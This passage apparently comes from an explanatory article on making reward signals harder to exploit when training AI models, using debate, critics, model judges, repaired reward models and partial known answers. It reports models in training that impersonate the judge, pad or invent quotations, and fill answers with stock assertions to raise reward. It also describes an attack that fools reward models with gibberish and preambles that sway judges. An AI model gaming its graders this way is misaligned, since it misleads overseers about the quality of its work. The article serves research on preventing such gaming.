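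The game's main limitation is that it needs known answers, both to train the verifier and to decide whether each role has succeeded. A developer could train the verifier on problems with known answers and use it on others, but solutions to those other problems might contain errors that no sneaky prover had produced in training.

### Giving the grader an opponent's arguments

Debate can be used without already knowing the correct answers. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers while a person or weaker model decides between them. Each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge can learn of errors that would be hard for the judge to find alone.

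There is some evidence that debate between AI models helps people judge claims more accurately. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the claims, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

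When weaker models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models were right about 85% of the time before the debate, so there were fewer mistakes to correct, and more correct answers to overturn, than with human judges.

Debaters can also exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, longer speeches, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers used only debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the figure shows what deliberate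 manipulation can do rather than what happens in a typical debate. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which may have persuaded people on its merits.

These experiments tested debate on finished models, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it during training at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model played both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of those eight votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

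Without the critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

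The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to attack nearly everything. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although the reply relied partly on bold type, capitals and accusations.

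A debate may not need several rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training them. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the pairs that didn't benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's view without testing it. Further replies made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

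In the pairs that did benefit, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. For the invented grader, who approves 60% of elegant wrong proofs, a critique of similar value might lower that to 50%. If a prover always writes elegantly, each extra percentage point of correct proofs would then raise its approval by 0.45 points, up from 0.35. The prover would have a stronger incentive to learn mathematics, but it could still gain approval by hiding mistakes.

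### Replacing the grader with a model

A model judge can grade thousands of proofs an hour without tiring, but it may still have human habits because developers usually build it from human writing and ratings. It can avoid the quirks of one person on a given day, though it tends to keep the habits that are common in its training data.

Some of a trained system's habits may come from either a human evaluator or a model judge. *SLMJury* (2026) examined small language models as judges and found that 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. A hurried person might also be more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

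Using several model judges may do little to reduce the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model confidently contradicted the reference label. The median verdict of three large language models matched the judging model's in 82 of them. Some of the labels may be mistaken, since four models disagreeing with a label is a reason to check it. But if the labels are right, the extra judges caught almost none of the errors. Discussion between judges can make matters worse. Carro and colleagues found that on panels of similar judges, a minority with the correct view gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong view did. The pattern reversed on diverse panels.

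A stronger judge helps. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* reports training a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using judges of different sizes from the same family. The table shows results on new problems before training and after 150 steps.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
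| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge prevented the decline, but its acceptance rate still rose by 11 points with no gain in accuracy. The acceptance rate rose in all three runs, so a developer who watched only that rate would have mistaken the rise for progress.

Reward models also have weaknesses that no person shares. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack reward models. A language model produces text as a series of numbered tokens. The researchers changed what each number stood for, so that a sensible answer turned into gibberish before the reward model scored it. They then used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to raise the score.

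The attack's main target was a reward model that ranked first on a public test. It gave reference answers written by GPT-5 an average score of 17.5. Gibberish from two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and outscored the reference answer to the same question 97.6% and 100% of the time, respectively. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored it. The high scores therefore came from particular sequences that training found, not from a general tendency to score nonsense highly.

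Ordinary training is less likely than the attack to find a reward model's weaknesses, because it starts from readable text and usually penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. The attack had no such penalty. Still, a developer can't list those weaknesses just by studying human taste, and a high benchmark rank doesn't show how the reward model will behave once a policy is trained against it.

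Inspecting the answers would not catch every attack. In 2025 researchers used judges' scores to train a model to write preambles, short texts that influence how another model answers. The preambles raised the answering model's scores without changing its weights, and the answers showed almost no sign of interference. The preamble writer also worked with answering models and judges that were not used in its training, which suggests that different judges share some preferences. Some preambles may have made the answers better as well as more appealing, but a rise in judges' scores is not enough to tell.

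### Repairing a reward model

Developers may be able to remove a reward model's weakness without retraining it, once they know what fools it. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one with a particular fault, such as citing a fake authority. In the legal and policy pairs, the two answers were almost equally long. Eight reward models chose the good answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, and their weaknesses differed. One model chose the good answer only 21% of the time when the other answer's only fault was missing caveats, which resembles the preference for confident answers that researchers have measured in people.

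These reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers, **h**, and score it with a list of weights, **w**:

score = **w** · **h**

HARVE averages the difference between the numbers representing the faulty answer and those representing the good answer, across the pairs that fooled the model. It then subtracts from **w** the part that points in that direction, multiplied by a strength α.

Suppose a reward model scores proofs only on soundness, with a weight of 1, and polish, with a weight of 0.8. A faulty proof has one unit less soundness than a good one and two units more polish, so it scores 0.6 higher. With the edit's strength, α, set to 1, the weights become 1.12 and 0.56, and the two proofs tie. With α at 1.25, the weights become 1.15 and 0.5, and the good proof scores 0.15 higher. The researchers chose a strength above 1 for all eight models.

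The edit raised the models' success on the targeted patterns by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than the better of two retraining methods, and needed only about twenty example pairs per pattern. But removing a weakness can also damage something useful that lies in the same direction. On a separate test, one edited model improved from 32% to 64% on ordinary conversation but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

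The edit also reduces the value of polish without removing it. In the two-number example, a faulty proof with three extra units of polish instead of two would still outscore the good one by 0.35. A policy in training could find such proofs, and the developer would then have to collect new examples and edit again. The edit also doesn't change patterns that nobody has noticed, such as the gibberish.

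### Adding some known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* that a few known answers could prevent a collapse that extra judges could not prevent. They trained a small language model on school mathematics. After each of its solutions, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward.

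Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as high as with training on the true answers. But with further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with stock assertions that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

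The researchers then gave the judge the true answer for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. The solver had no access to these answers and no way to identify which problems had them.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor what the judge counts as correct. The size of the penalty may also matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that honest solutions are right 90% of the time and solutions full of stock phrases 20% of the time. Without the true answer, the judge gives "yes" a probability of 95% for honest solutions and 99% for those full of stock phrases. When the judge sees the true answer, it gives "yes" a probability of 99% for right answers and 0.1% for wrong ones.

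| | Honest solutions | Stock phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, true answer hidden | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Average reward, true answer shown | −0.70 | −5.53 |

Stock phrases earn 0.04 more reward than honest solutions on each problem where the answer is hidden from the judge, and 4.83 less on each problem where the judge sees it. Honest solutions earn more on average if the judge sees the answer to at least 0.8% of problems. This share is so low because the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "yes", which heavily penalizes a confident "no". If the reward were the probability itself, the share would have to be more than 5%.

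Such a small share would not always be enough. If the judge were less sure about honest work, and gave it 70% instead of 95%, stock phrases would gain more on each unchecked problem, and the judge would need to see about 7% of the answers. Lower confidence is likely on hard problems, where a judge has more trouble recognising good work.

Known answers would also fail if the prover could recognise the problems that have them. It could then solve those honestly and use stock phrases on the rest. The two kinds of problem may be easy to tell apart if only textbook exercises have known answers and the prover's real work is research. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model similarly learned to exploit the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice, because it could tell them apart from the others.

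Checking problems with known answers helps only if the grader's weakness also shows up on those problems. Stock phrases work on any problem, so checking a few problems discourages them everywhere. If the grader overlooks a gap only in long geometry proofs, no number of checks on algebra problems would discourage such gaps.

Finally, rewarding a model for matching a known answer does not check its reasoning, and rewarding it based on a judge's opinion of the reasoning can work better. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the solver the true answer with each training problem, then gave it a random answer in the test. A solver rewarded for matching the true answer had learned to justify whatever answer it received, but one rewarded when the judge thought its reasoning led from the question to the answer still got more than 80% right.

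### What each change costs and removes

| Change | Main cost | Habits it can remove | Habits it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the feedback | A model of how trainers respond | When people praise, punish or stay silent | Repeated mistakes about quality |
| Train for checkable work | Known answers and some accuracy | Missing errors in work that is hard to follow | Missing errors unlike those in training |
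| Add a critic or debate | A second role to train and more for the grader to read | Missing errors that a critic can point out | A weakness for rhetoric |
| Use a better or repaired model judge | More computing, or examples of each known weakness | Tiredness, personal quirks and known biases | Biases that judges share or nobody has found |
| Add some known answers | Reliable answers to a share of the problems | Any habit that raises reward for wrong answers on those problems | Habits that affect only other problems, or only the reasoning |

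None of these changes deals with the order of the problems, but shuffling unrelated problems during training does, at almost no cost.

When a grader favors elegant solutions, the best remedy depends on the kind of mathematics. If the problems have numerical answers, the easiest remedy is to check against known answers. Checking a small share of the problems may be enough, because an elegant mistake often leads to a wrong number. A proof of a given theorem has no final number to compare, so the designer needs either a proof checker or a person who can find the gap in the reasoning. A critic can help if it is better than the grader at finding gaps and the grader looks at the line it flags.

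Reinterpreting the feedback is easy but would help little here, because this grader responds to every proof and is sometimes wrong about what makes a proof good. A model judge is harder to assess. It may favor elegant proofs more or less than the grader does, and the designer can test this by giving it elegant and plain versions of the same faulty proofs. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. A model judge fitted to this grader's verdicts adds no such evidence, however many proofs it marks.
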